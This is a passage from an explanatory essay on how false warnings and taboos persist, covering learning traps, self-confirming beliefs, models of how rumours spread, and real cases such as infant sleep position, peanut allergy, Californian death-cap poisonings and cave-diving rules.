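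People may also dismiss evidence from outside their own group. *Never eat a Pigeon with a Pumpkin* (Sandberg and Fisher, 2024) quotes the biochemist N. W. Pirie, who remarked that food taboos last for centuries in communities that know other people eat the food without harm. People who keep a taboo can reply that outsiders have different bodies or gods. The reply about bodies is sometimes right, since fava beans are dangerous only to people with a certain inherited trait.

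### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. In 2001, the organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named the *hot stove effect* after this remark. A learner who gets a bad first impression of something stops trying it, and so gets no more evidence about it. Someone with a mistaken good impression keeps trying it and is likely to discover the mistake. Mistaken bad impressions therefore tend to last longer than mistaken good ones.

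Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, study the effect with a simple repeated choice. A safe option always pays 1, while a risky option pays 1.5 on average but less than 1 about 31 per cent of the time. A learner who gave up on the risky option after one such low payment would miss out on an average of 0.5 on every later choice and would never know it.

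Few learners give up that quickly. In the simulations, each learner keeps an estimate of what each option is worth. Let α be how far the latest payment moves the estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way), and let β be how strongly the learner favours the option that currently looks better. In this task, learners end up preferring the safe option in the long run if

α(β + 1) > 2.

With α at 0.5 and β at 7, the left side is 4, and the learner ends up avoiding the better option. With α at 0.1, the left side is 0.8, and the learner comes to prefer the risky option. People are most likely to make this mistake if they react strongly to their latest experience and seldom go back to an option that has disappointed them.

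A false warning can have the same effect on someone who has never had a bad experience. A child whose mother tells her a berry is deadly starts with a bad impression of it and has even less reason to try it than the cat had to try a cold stove.

### Learning traps

Psychologists call a false belief of this kind a *learning trap* and have produced such traps in the laboratory. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, asked people to collect honey from cartoon bees. Approaching a friendly bee earned one point, and approaching a dangerous one lost five. Avoiding a bee earned nothing and gave no information about it. The bees differed in several features, and only those with a certain combination of two, such as spots and antennae, were dangerous.

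Many people learned to avoid all the spotted bees. They were never stung and usually thought they had mastered the game, but they were missing a third of the friendly bees. In the original version of the task (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), about 45 per cent of people settled on such a rule and only about 20 per cent found the right one.

More practice did not help the 19 trapped people who went on playing alone in the second of Budiono and colleagues' three experiments. None of them found the right rule. Another 25 played with a partner, a computer program that followed the right rule. They could see which bees it approached but not what happened next, and a third of them escaped the trap. In the third experiment, trapped people also read a description of the partner's rule, and 80 per cent escaped, so many of those who had a partner in the second experiment had probably failed to work out what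 it was doing.

A partner with a different false belief could also have helped. Someone who avoids every bee with antennae still approaches spotted bees without them, the friendly bees that the trapped person is missing. But fewer than 10 per cent of trapped people escaped after watching such a partner, and just over 30 per cent did when they could also read the partner's rule. More than 15 per cent of those who read the rule adopted it and so fell into a different trap. Budiono and colleagues suggest that these partners looked incompetent because they avoided half of the bees that the trapped person already knew were friendly.

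Hayes, Young and colleagues had more success with a similar game and 324 people in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*. Their trapped players paused to watch 32 of another player's choices, then resumed playing. Nearly 40 per cent found the right rule after watching someone use it, and about 30 per cent did so after watching someone with a different false belief. Of those who watched someone make the same mistake they were making, 93 per cent stayed trapped. Watching someone use a worse rule did not mislead people who already knew the right one. Hayes and colleagues think watching many choices without interruption made it easier to work out the other player's rule.

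Two neighbouring villages with different taboos could learn from each other if each eats something that the other forbids. But a villager who sees her neighbours refuse a fish that she has eaten all her life may conclude that they know nothing about food, and ignore that they eat a berry that her own village forbids.

A trapped player in the bee game can correct the mistake by risking a few points, while the villager believes that she would be risking her life. But the villager can see that her neighbours are still alive, whereas the experimenters hid the results of the partner's choices.

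### When copying reduces the bias

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found that copying each other can help people choose better even when most of the group has wrongly learned to avoid something. They had 185 people choose between safe and risky options alone and 400 do so in groups of two to eight, where they could see what the others chose but not what they earned. When the risky option was the better one, people who gave more weight to the others' choices took the risk more often, though most people still preferred the safe option.

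An invented example shows how this can happen. A woman who has had bad luck with the risky option would, on her own, choose the safe one 90 per cent of the time. Her group chooses the safe one 70 per cent of the time. If she copies a random member on a quarter of her turns, she tries the risky option 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, even though the group mostly avoids it. She may then do well and choose the risky option more often, and others may copy her.

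The benefit disappears if people follow the majority too closely. Suppose that, when she copies, her chance of choosing an option depends on the fourth power of the number of people choosing it. She then tries the risky option only about 8 per cent of the time, less often than she would alone. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's model, a group of strong conformists can settle on either option, depending on which was more popular at the start.

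Copying also cannot help if nobody still tries the risky option. If the rest of the group always chose the safe option, the woman would try the risky one only 7.5 per cent of the time. A food that a whole village avoids is therefore the hardest case, because anyone who copies her neighbours becomes even less likely to be the first to taste it.

Copying can also weaken a true warning. In one version of the experiment, the risky option was a bad bet, and copying made people slightly more likely to take it. This could be a serious problem with deadly foods, because the only people others can still see eating the food are those who have survived it.

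### The river and the lightning

A *self-confirming belief* keeps its holders from doing what would refute it, so it fits everything they observe. In *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine ask which of these beliefs can last among people who learn sensibly from experience and are patient enough to experiment.

Fudenberg and Levine take their main example from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of laws from ancient Babylon. Under its second law, a man accused of a crime had to jump into the river. If he sank, his accuser took his house. If he came out unhurt, his accuser was put to death and he took the accuser's house. The law seems to depend on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why rulers who could persuade people of that did not instead persuade them that lightning strikes criminals.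 That belief would deter crime just as well, without witnesses or judges.

The belief about lightning would not last, because young people could test it. Patient ones would commit a few crimes, find that lightning was no more likely to strike them than anyone else, and keep committing crimes. Under the river law, young criminals face accusers and the river, so they learn, correctly, that crime leaves them worse off. The false belief is about what happens after a false accusation, which people can make only after someone has committed a crime. Since crimes are rare, an accuser would seldom be able to use what she learned from a false accusation, so she has little reason to try one.

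An example with invented numbers shows her mistake. In a simplified version of the law, an accuser must name either the criminal or an innocent person, and she dies if the person she names survives the river. Suppose that the river drowns half of the people who jump in, guilty or not, that death is a loss of 100, and that a crime or a false accusation brings a gain of 20. Committing a crime then has an expected value of 20 − 50 = −30, so the law deters it. Naming the criminal has an expected value of −50 for the accuser, because half of the guilty survive. She believes the innocent never drown, so she thinks naming an innocent person would be worse, at 20 − 100 = −80. She never finds out that it would actually be better, at 20 − 50 = −30.

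In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each person does what is best given their beliefs, which are correct about everything that normally happens but may be wrong about what would happen if people behaved differently. The more familiar *Nash equilibrium* also requires each person to be right about the results of changing their own behaviour. Fudenberg and Levine show that people who live long enough and care enough about the future will experiment, and so lose any false belief that a single departure from normal behaviour would expose. A false belief can survive if it takes two departures to expose it, such as a crime followed by a false accusation.

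Accidents would also expose the belief about lightning sooner. If each unusual act happened by mistake one time in 100, a crime would happen one time in 100, but a crime followed by a false accusation only one time in 10,000. However, Fudenberg and Levine point out that the criminal might also be the accuser. He could then create chances to make false accusations whenever he liked, and might discover the truth.

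A false warning that a berry is deadly can last even though one bite would refute it. This theory seems to imply that false food taboos should not last, because eating a forbidden berry is a single departure from normal behaviour. But people in the model who suffer a punishment go on playing and can benefit later from what they learn, which nobody can do after a fatal meal. A belief in a useless antidote may be even harder to refute, since someone has to eat the berry before anyone can find out whether the antidote works.

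### Pigeon and pumpkin

Many kitchens in Myanmar have a poster warning against eating certain pairs of foods together. According to the poster, coconut with honey causes nausea, pork with curdled milk causes diarrhoea, and pigeon with pumpkin kills. Sandberg and Fisher looked for evidence that the pairings were dangerous and found nothing convincing, though some ingredients, such as moonseed vine, are poisonous on their own. The beliefs are at least 80 years old, but nobody knows how they began.

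Sandberg and Fisher suggest that one unlucky meal could start such a belief. Someone might know of 1,000 meals with pigeon and 1,000 with pumpkin. If there are 50 ingredients and people combine them at random, about 20 of those meals would have contained both. One person might then fall ill for an unrelated reason after eating the two together.

A simple statistical rule estimates the chance that a food is safe as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of meals and *s* is the number after which nobody fell ill. The illness lowers the estimate for pigeon alone from 1000/1001 to 1000/1002, or by about 0.1 percentage points. It lowers the estimate for pigeon with pumpkin from 20/21 to 20/22, or by about 4.3 percentage points, which is about 43 times as much.

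The number of possible pairs also makes coincidences likely. Fifty ingredients make 1,225 pairs, and Sandberg and Fisher put the risk of food poisoning at about one in 10,000 meals. If people had eaten each pair 20 times, two or three pairs would have been followed by food poisoning just by chance.

The calculation depends on treating the pair as a new food about which people know almost nothing. Even before the illness, the rule gives pigeon with pumpkin a 4.8 per cent chance of making someone ill, although both ingredients have an excellent record. Someone who reasoned that two safe foods are usually safe together would change her mind much less. Sandberg and Fisher also note that a careful person would see how uncertain an estimate from 20 meals is. But they think ordinary people hearing about a death would be more likely to overreact than to correct for this.

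Real cases suggest that one death can start a rumour. After President Zachary Taylor died in 1850, the story spread that he had eaten cherries with iced milk, and some Americans came to believe the combination was harmful. In 2013, a three-year-old girl in China died shortly after having persimmons and milk, and rumours followed that persimmons were dangerous with milk, crab and other foods. Other beliefs may come from something people can see. Tonic water curdles Irish cream liqueur in the glass, and some people in Belgium and the Netherlands think the mixture forms stones in the stomach.

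A few combinations really are dangerous, so dismissing all such warnings would be a mistake. The common ink cap is an edible mushroom, but drinking alcohol with it can cause flushing, vomiting and a racing heart within about 15 minutes.

### How the belief spreads

Copying alone can make a whole community agree on a false warning. In the simplest of Sandberg and Fisher's models, nobody learns anything from eating. Each newborn copies an opinion about a food from the people around it, and newborns gradually replace the old. Eventually everybody agrees that the food is safe or that it is dangerous, and which one is a matter of chance. In a village of 100, a single dissenter's opinion has a 1 per cent chance of becoming universal. Smaller communities reach agreement sooner.

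Their fuller model has 100 people and 40 foods. Every meal has the same one in 1,000 chance of making someone ill, so all the foods are equally dangerous. Each person has an estimate of each food's risk, from 0 to 1, and always refuses a food they rate above 0.5. Illness moves the estimate 95 per cent of the way towards 1, while a meal that causes no illness has a much weaker effect. Each day, everyone tells someone else about one food. Listeners move 95 per cent of the way towards the speaker's estimate if it is higher than their own, but only 30 per cent if it is lower.

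Suppose Ann rates the danger of a food at 0.9 and Ben rates it at 0.1. If Ann warns Ben, his estimate rises to 0.86 and he stops eating the food. If Ben instead reassures Ann, her estimate falls only to 0.66, so she still refuses it.

In the simulation, people came to avoid some foods and not others, although all were equally safe. Their opinions of the avoided foods changed little, because few people ate them and learned otherwise. On day 1,500, Sandberg and Fisher added a poster that moved everyone's estimates 10 per cent of the way towards one person's opinions each day. The poster influenced people less each day than a single warning from a friend would, but it affected everyone at once, and without other influences it would move someone more than halfway to those opinions in a week. The population soon settled on a largely fixed set of beliefs.

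This model assumes that people respond more strongly to warnings than to reassurance, so the simulation cannot be evidence that they do. It shows only that false food rules could arise and last under that assumption.

### Whether people really prefer warnings

Fessler and colleagues provide some evidence that people believe warnings more readily than good news. Volunteers in their first experiment found warnings slightly more believable, and a repeat with 977 people gave much the same result. Statements about hazards averaged 4.59 on a seven-point scale, and statements about benefits 4.16. People who thought the world was dangerous were a little more inclined to believe the hazards, but not the benefits.

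The researchers then looked at what people pass on. Seven students judged whether each of 220 popular urban legends described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. They identified hazards about three times as often as benefits. In 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, hazards were about 1.5 times as common as benefits.

These counts do not show that people believed the warnings more readily. Frightening stories may also be easier to remember or more exciting to tell, and Fessler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart. Any of them would help false warnings spread. If warnings and reassurances started out equally common, but each person who heard a warning told 1.1 others on average and each person who heard a reassurance told one, warnings would be almost seven times as common after 20 rounds.

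### A tradition made in a laboratory

People who fear punishment can keep up a pointless custom even when nobody ever punishes them. The psychologists Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson showed this in four experiments with 120 people, which their institute describes in *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015). Each person chose between two pictures, A and B, 20 times. The experimenters said a wrong choice would bring an unpleasant electric shock, which the participants had already felt. In the first experiment, neither picture brought a shock.

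Before choosing, the participants watched a video of someone who picked A every time, but the video didn't show the results. They then chose A more than 95 per cent of the time. The experimenters promised other participants a chance to win cinema tickets instead of threatening them with a shock, and this group chose A only 60 per cent of the time.

Lindström and Olsson tested whether the habit would outlast the people who began it. Ten people watched the original video and made their choices. Ten new people then each watched one of the first ten, and so on for five generations. The last generation still chose A 95 per cent of the time.

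Lindström and Olsson argue that false warnings survive through a combination of copying and relief. Someone who expects a shock and does not get one feels that she chose well and is more likely to make the same choice again. *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015) reports simulations in which copying and relief were enough to create and maintain traditions, even when punishment was rare or never happened.

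In another of the experiments, the shocks were real but came at random, and participants copied the video less than 70 per cent of the time. They became less willing to copy when copying did not protect them. People who obey a false warning about a harmless food never see it fail in this way, because that food never poisons them.

The participants gave up nothing by choosing A. A family that avoids a nourishing food loses that nourishment every day, so it has more reason to experiment. Five generations in the laboratory also took far less time than five generations in a village, where children can question a rule for years. The experiment shows how a harmless habit can persist under threat, but not how long people would keep a habit that left them hungry.

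### Why a pointless taboo may be useful

False warnings might also last if groups that have them do as well as groups that don't, or even better. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with simulated foragers that learn by trial and error. Each forager earns 4 points for an ordinary berry. One of the 24 kinds of berry is poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after a forager eats it, every berry earns that forager only 1 point. Without taboos, the foragers never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal.

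In a second version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. A forager that ate it looked a different colour to the others. Any of them could then earn 15 points by punishing it, and the offender lost 35. Punishing an innocent forager took 35 points from the victim and 20 from the punisher. The foragers learned whom to punish before they learned to avoid the berry that led to punishment.

A third version also made one harmless berry taboo. At first the foragers broke the rules more often, because there were twice as many forbidden berries. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than the foragers with only one taboo, and they were better at avoiding the poison. They were also less likely to relapse into punishing the innocent. Köster and colleagues think the extra taboo helped because it gave the foragers more practice recognizing and punishing offenders.

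In total earnings, this advantage held only during the middle part of training, because the foragers with the pointless taboo also bore the losses from punishing each other over a harmless berry. The experimenters supplied the taboos, the change of colour and the reward for punishing, so the simulation does not explain where a pointless taboo would come from. The pointless taboo also covered only one of 23 harmless kinds of berry, so a group that forbade a third of its harmless foods, like the people of the imaginary valley, would lose much more from the same practice.

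### How false warnings accumulate

A community that rarely invents false warnings can still accumulate many if it almost never gets rid of them. Suppose two new ones appear each generation, and each existing one has a 1 per cent chance per generation of being refuted and dropped. The number stops growing when losses match gains, at 2 / 0.01 = 200. If the chance of refutation were 20 per cent, the number would settle at 10.

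The larger number takes a long time to build up. If *r* is the chance of refutation, a community that starts with no false warnings has

(2 / *r*)(1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

of them after *n* generations. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, it has about 36 if *r* is 1 per cent, and almost 10 if *r* is 20 per cent. The second community has practically reached its limit, while the first has more than 160 still to come.

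Forgetting would also limit the number of false warnings. If people forgot 5 per cent of their warnings in each generation, the first community would end up with about 34 instead of 200. But they would forget true warnings as well, and a community that relied on forgetting could lose a warning like the one on Simeulue before the next tsunami.

Now suppose each community also has 10 true warnings that it never forgets. In the long run, only about 5 per cent of the first community's warnings are true, compared with half of the second's. If a warning is worth obeying when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being true, as in the valley, a newcomer who cannot tell the true warnings from the false ones should still obey them all in both communities. As long as everyone does so, nobody finds out which warnings to drop.

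### A test that no member would choose

Someone could break this deadlock by eating a forbidden plant. In the newcomer's valley, the trial was barely worthwhile for a group of 16. A village of 100 would gain far more from it, but the volunteer would face the same risk.

She has a 13.6 per cent chance of losing 1,000, so her expected loss is 136. Her expected gain is less than 9, so she should refuse. But if the plant is harmless, all 100 people gain 10 each, so the village's expected gain is about 864, or 727 after subtracting her expected loss.

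In principle, the others could pay her to take the test. She would need about 128 to make up for the risk, or 1.29 from each of the other 99 people, who would each expect to gain about 8.6 from the test. But anyone who refused to pay would still learn the result, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

Many people would also think it wrong to pay someone to risk her life for a food the village can do without. Adding up everyone's gains leaves out this objection, because enough slightly better meals for others can outweigh any one person's death. If the village used this method to decide on each plant separately, it would test all 330 of the valley's forbidden plants, gaining 285 new foods and killing 45 of its 100 people.

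## What untested warnings cost and how they can be tested safely

A village can find out which of its warnings are false without poisoning anyone, but people have often been slow to use safer tests. In the twentieth century, doctors' advice to parents about how babies should sleep and what they should eat did great harm before anyone tested it properly. People have also died because they lacked a good warning or ignored one, among them mushroom pickers in California and divers in flooded caves.

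### Babies on their backs

The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended laying babies on their backs to sleep in the 1955 edition of his best-selling *Baby and Child Care*, but on their fronts in the 1956 edition. He later explained that a baby who vomits while lying on his back is "more likely to choke on the vomitus", and that a baby on his back tends to keep his head turned to the same side, which may flatten it.

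Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, examined 83 books and pamphlets on infant care available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share of them recommended front sleeping, and many repeated Spock's arguments. Nobody had tested the plausible fear of choking, and it turned out to be wrong. According to *Maternal knowledge and practice of safe infant sleep position in South Ethiopia*, lying flat on the back does not make babies more likely to choke, even if they have reflux. Spock was closer to the truth about flattened heads, which *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports became more common there as back sleeping spread.

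Some doctors had already suspected that front sleeping was dangerous. In 1944, a pathologist in New York State named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of the babies who seemed to have suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. Health officials began a campaign against front sleeping. A year later, a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces and found that layers of blankets did not lower the oxygen in the air they breathed, but a rubber sheet did. The babies also moved if they could not breathe. Woolley rejected Abramson's theory, partly because it made parents feel guilty, and the campaign soon ended.

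Better evidence came from comparing babies who had died of sudden infant death syndrome (sudden death that remains unexplained after investigation) with healthy babies from the same communities. Researchers had published two such studies by 1970. When Gilbert and colleagues combined them, the odds of sudden death were 2.93 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The true figure could plausibly have been between 1.15 and 7.47, but the difference was statistically significant.

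Nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no more appeared until 1986, although several researchers had collected data. One of them, Bergman, found that 85 per cent of the dead babies in a large American study had been lying on their fronts. He claimed that the proportion was similar in the wider community, but reported no figures for living babies.

Britain launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. As parents in many countries stopped laying babies on their fronts, sudden infant deaths fell by 50 to 70 per cent. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that 11,000 more babies died in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991 than would have died at the rate of the year after the campaign. They attribute at least 50,000 more deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia to the advice to lay babies on their fronts. They conclude that a systematic review of the evidence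 from 1970 would have revealed the danger at least 15 years earlier and might have prevented many of these deaths.

These estimates are rough, and they attribute the whole fall in deaths to the change in sleeping position. The *Clinical Evidence Handbook* points out that sudden infant deaths had begun to fall in some countries before the campaigns. But even if front sleeping caused only half of the estimated excess, the advice would still have killed about 30,000 babies.

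The evidence in 1970 was thin, but parents did not need certainty to start laying a baby on his back, which might flatten his head a little but might also save his life. By the threshold rule, even a modest probability that front sleeping was dangerous would have been enough reason to stop recommending it.

### How good parents hid bad advice

The danger of front sleeping was harder to see because families who follow health advice tend to have babies at lower risk anyway. Gilbert and colleagues call this the *healthy adopter* effect. Suppose that front sleeping triples the risk of death, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 for babies in better-off families and from 3 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000 for babies in poorer families. If doctors recommend front sleeping and only the better-off families comply, 3 babies in 1,000 die in each position, and the advice looks harmless.

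If doctors then recommend back sleeping and again only the better-off families comply, front sleeping looks nine times as dangerous as back sleeping. The real figures changed in the same direction, though by less. The odds of death were 2.95 times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping in studies from before the advice changed, and 6.91 times as high in later studies. Parents may also have been reluctant to admit using a position doctors had warned against.

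The same problem could affect studies today. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that one-fifth of American mothers still don't lay their babies on their backs. If these babies face other dangers too, simply comparing them with babies who sleep on their backs will exaggerate the danger of their sleeping position.

### Peanuts in infancy

In the 1990s, many doctors believed that babies who ate peanuts early were more likely to become allergic to them. British guidelines in 1998 and American ones in 2000 recommended that babies at high risk, and their mothers during pregnancy and breastfeeding, avoid foods that often cause allergies. According to *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware*, American parents were told to wait until a child was three before offering peanuts. Experts withdrew the advice in 2008 because studies had failed to show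 that avoidance helped, but they still did not know whether eating peanuts early was better.

A comparison between countries suggested that it was. In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) describe their earlier finding that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Israeli children of similar ancestry. British babies typically ate no peanut in their first year, while Israeli babies usually started at about seven months. The similar ancestry made a genetic explanation less likely, but children's lives in the two countries differed in many other ways.

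Du Toit and colleagues therefore ran a trial called LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy) with 640 babies between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Before the trial, they pricked each baby's skin with peanut extract. They left out 76 babies who developed a bump more than 4 millimetres wide, because they were probably allergic already. They randomly assigned the others to either eat peanuts regularly or avoid them until the age of five.

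Babies in the eating group first ate peanut in a test. Those with no bump ate 2 grams of peanut protein at once, while those with a small bump ate increasing doses. Seven babies reacted, mostly with skin symptoms, and the researchers told their parents to avoid peanuts. The others ate at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, usually as a snack of puffed maize and peanut butter. At age five, nearly all the children in both groups ate peanut in another test for allergy.

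| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanuts | Allergic at five after eating peanuts |
|---|---|---|
| No bump | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small bump | 35.3% | 10.6% |

The LEAP Study website reports that, overall, 17 per cent of the children who avoided peanuts became allergic, compared with 3 per cent of those who ate them. On these figures, avoidance caused about one extra case for every seven high-risk babies who avoided peanuts. No child in the trial died, and the two groups had similar rates of serious illness.

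American experts then reversed the old advice, first for babies at high risk in 2015 and more widely in 2017. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) used young children's health records and found that the share diagnosed with peanut allergy fell by 43 per cent, from 0.79 per cent before the new advice to 0.45 per cent after the 2017 version.

The new advice may not explain the whole drop. The study did not measure what the children ate, and HCPLive's *Early Peanut Introduction Guidelines Linked to Drop in Food Allergy Rates* (2025) notes that an analysis of the trend over time found no statistically significant fall in peanut allergy alone. In surveys, only 29 per cent of paediatricians said they had fully adopted the 2017 guidelines. In Australia, by contrast, the share of families introducing peanut early rose from 28 to 89 per cent after new advice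 in 2016. But a commentary quoted in InSight+'s *Early peanut exposure embraced by Aussie parents* suggests that the trial's results may not apply to the general population. It also suggests that early peanut introduction may have slowed a rise in allergy that would otherwise have continued.

Reversing the advice may have brought its own harms. In *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions*, Chin, Doroudchi and colleagues (2025) found that visits for food reactions rose from about 21 to 109 per 10,000 infant emergency visits at the University of California, Los Angeles, between 2013 and 2024. The most serious reactions, which needed repeated adrenaline or a hospital stay, did not become significantly more common. The study included only 162 infant visits for food reactions, 17 of them for peanuts, and nobody knows how many of the families had followed the new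 advice.

### What these warnings share with taboos

The warnings about back sleeping and peanuts came from modern experts rather than ancient taboos. Doctors gave reasons for them, and nobody thought spirits would punish a parent who disobeyed. Medical organisations could also withdraw them, as they did with the peanut advice after about ten years.

But parents who obeyed these warnings didn't learn whether they were true, just as villagers who avoid a forbidden berry don't learn whether it is poisonous. A mother who laid her baby on his front never found out that he would not have choked on his back. Sudden infant death was rare enough that almost every parent who followed the advice had a healthy baby, and so had reason to trust it.

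The peanut warning could also help cause the harm it predicted, whereas a harmless berry stays harmless however long people avoid it. A child who had avoided peanuts for three years might come out in hives at her first taste. Her parents would probably be glad they had waited, even though waiting may have made her allergic.

Expert advice can also spread much further than a local taboo. Villagers who forbid a food may have neighbours who still eat it, but when doctors in many countries recommend the same sleeping position for babies, there are fewer babies in other positions to compare them with.

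### Mushrooms that look like the ones at home

Some people poisoned in the Californian mushroom outbreak seem to have followed a habit that was safe where they learned it. By May 2026, 50 people had been hospitalized after eating death caps or western destroying angels, a related species. Four had died and four had needed liver transplants, according to a state announcement in YubaNet's *El Niño Rains Could Trigger Another Poisonous Wild Mushroom Surge* (2026). The state's previous major outbreak, in 2016, involved 14 people, according to the California Department of Public Health's *CDPH Warns of Rising Illnesses from Ongoing Unseasonal Bloom* (2026).

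Brandecker and colleagues report that many of the patients had picked similar-looking mushrooms in other countries. A 49-year-old man ate mushrooms like those he had eaten in Mexico and died after a week in hospital. Most patients who told the California Department of Public Health which language they preferred chose Spanish, while others spoke Mixteco, Mam, Mandarin, Russian or Ukrainian. These facts do not show that migrants make this mistake more often than other foragers, because nobody knows how many people in each group pick mushrooms.

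A migrant can make the mistake even if she has learned carefully from experience. Suppose she has eaten a certain pale mushroom 500 times at home and never fallen ill. By the simple statistical rule that Sandberg and Fisher applied to pigeon and pumpkin, the chance that the next one will harm her is 1 in 502, well below a threshold of 1 per cent. But if one in ten mushrooms that look the same in a Californian park is a death cap, her real risk there is 10 per cent. Her 500 meals are good evidence about the mushrooms at home but almost none about those in California.

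The health department advises against picking and eating any wild mushrooms, because even experienced foragers can mistake a deadly species for a safe one. This advice protects anyone who follows it, but they also have to give up all the edible species. That may be a real loss to families who have always gathered mushrooms or who are short of food. One of the patients had eaten the mushrooms because of hunger or poverty.

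Some local experts would prefer to teach people about mushrooms. Debbie Viess, a co-founder of the Bay Area Mycological Society, told LAist that it was more important to direct people to places where they could learn about the dangers. *Death caps in Mendocino County turn up in Ukiah neighborhoods, sightings show* (Coryell, 2026) reports that a mushroom club on the Mendocino coast also advises people to learn the mushrooms first. But a woman who has gathered mushrooms since childhood may think she has already learned them. She may also ignore a ban on all wild mushrooms, because she knows from experience that some are good.

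It may be more persuasive to tell her that a deadly mushroom in California looks like the one she knows. The state's posters pointed out such resemblances, so they gave people a reason for the warning, as the smong story did on Simeulue. Still, 12 of the outbreak's 50 cases came after mid-April, months after the campaign began. In November 2026, the department warned that heavy rain could bring another surge. The number of poisonings next season will depend partly on the weather, so nobody will be able to tell from that number alone whether people heeded the warnings.

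### Rules drawn from the deaths of cave divers

Cave divers have made their sport safer by studying how other divers died. A diver in trouble inside a flooded cave has a rock ceiling overhead and cannot swim straight up to the air. The American cave diver Sheck Exley analysed fatal accidents and set out rules for avoiding them in *Basic Cave Diving: A Blueprint for Survival* (1979). Best Publishing Company's *Cave Diving Safety* lists the five rules that divers now learn from such analysis:

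- Keep a continuous guideline to the surface.
- Save two-thirds of the air supply for the way out.
- Carry at least three lights.
- Stay within the safe depth for the gas being breathed.
- Be well trained and mentally prepared.

Divers can work out why most of these rules make sense, unlike the women of Yasawa, who often could not explain their food taboos. A kick can stir up silt and hide the exit, but a diver can still follow a line by touch. If each light fails on one dive in 20, independently of the others, all three will fail on only one dive in 8,000.

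The air rule follows from arithmetic. A diver who turns back after using a third of her air needs another third to get out, which leaves a third for emergencies. If her partner loses all his air at the farthest point, the two of them need two-thirds of a tank to get out, which is exactly what she has left. But if fear makes them both breathe 50% faster, they will run out of air two-thirds of the way back. A diver who understands this knows she needs a larger reserve in a difficult cave. The rule also limits her enjoyment, since she can go only two-thirds as far as someone who turns back with half a tank.

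Later studies of deaths are consistent with the rules. *American Cave Diving Fatalities 1969-2007* (Buzzacott, Zeigler and colleagues, 2009) examined 368 deaths. Yearly deaths peaked in the mid-1970s and then fell. Most of the divers drowned, usually after running out of gas because they had got lost or started with too little. Untrained divers were more likely than trained ones to have gone in without a guideline, enough lights or enough gas. *Thirty years of American cave diving fatalities* (Potts, Buzzacott and Denoble, 2016) identified 161 divers who died between 1985 and 2015, including 67 trained cave divers and 87 untrained ones. Yearly deaths fell over this period too.

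These studies can't show how much the rules helped, because they don't include the dives that ended safely. If trained divers made 100,000 dives and untrained divers made 10,000, the untrained divers were about 13 times as likely to die on each dive, but if both groups made the same number of dives, they were only 1.3 times as likely. Finding that most dead divers had broken a rule also means little unless we know how many living divers break it. Bergman made the same kind of mistake when he dismissed front sleeping without counting how healthy babies slept.

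Deaths may also have fallen because divers had better equipment or because fewer untrained people entered caves. But a comparison of trained and untrained divers could underestimate how much the rules help. Buzzacott and colleagues found that the trained divers who died had gone deeper and further into caves, and had more often been alone. The rescue organisation IUCRR reports that trained divers made up a growing share of the deaths, after a period when cave divers had felt "immune". That share could grow even if training worked well, because a larger share of cave divers had been trained.

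A rule also cannot protect people who have not heard of it or do not believe it. *Accident Analysis*, from the American cave-diving society NSS-CDS, discusses a group that broke all the rules in 1986 and points out that only certified cave divers really knew those rules. The same year, four people without cave training arrived at Peacock Springs in Florida with one light each and no guideline. Trained divers at the spring offered them advice, but the four went in anyway.

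The best reason to carry a guideline and spare air is that anyone can see how they would help a lost diver, though the statistics add some support. Rules drawn from past accidents may be less useful to someone attempting what nobody has done before. Exley died in 1994 while trying to set a depth record in a flooded sinkhole in Mexico.

### What each kind of test can miss

Records of accidents and near misses can reveal a danger nobody has warned about. They are much less useful for exposing a false warning, because people who obey it have no accidents to report. Doctors who kept a register of peanut reactions in 2000 might have taken every new case as another reason to keep babies away from peanuts.

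Records also depend on someone recognizing what happened. Brandecker and colleagues think that many milder mushroom poisonings in California went unreported. Even recorded deaths can mislead if doctors change how they classify them. *The changing concept of sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) suggests that some of the more recent fall in American sudden infant deaths may have come from deaths being recorded under other causes. Reports of near misses add survivors' accounts, but survivors may not know how close they came to dying.

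Toxicologists can test a forbidden plant without anyone tasting it. In the imaginary valley, a forbidden plant has a 13.6 per cent chance of being lethal. Even if harmless plants always pass the laboratory's tests, the tests must catch about 94 per cent of lethal plants for a pass to lower that chance below 1 per cent. Chemists may miss a lethal plant because they do not know to look for its poison or because their sample happens to contain little of it.

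Experimenters can also test the wrong explanation. Woolley showed that babies could breathe under blankets and concluded that lying face down did not kill them. But Gilbert and colleagues think that front sleeping probably makes babies harder to rouse and weakens their control of breathing and heartbeat, effects that Woolley could not have detected by measuring the oxygen under a blanket.

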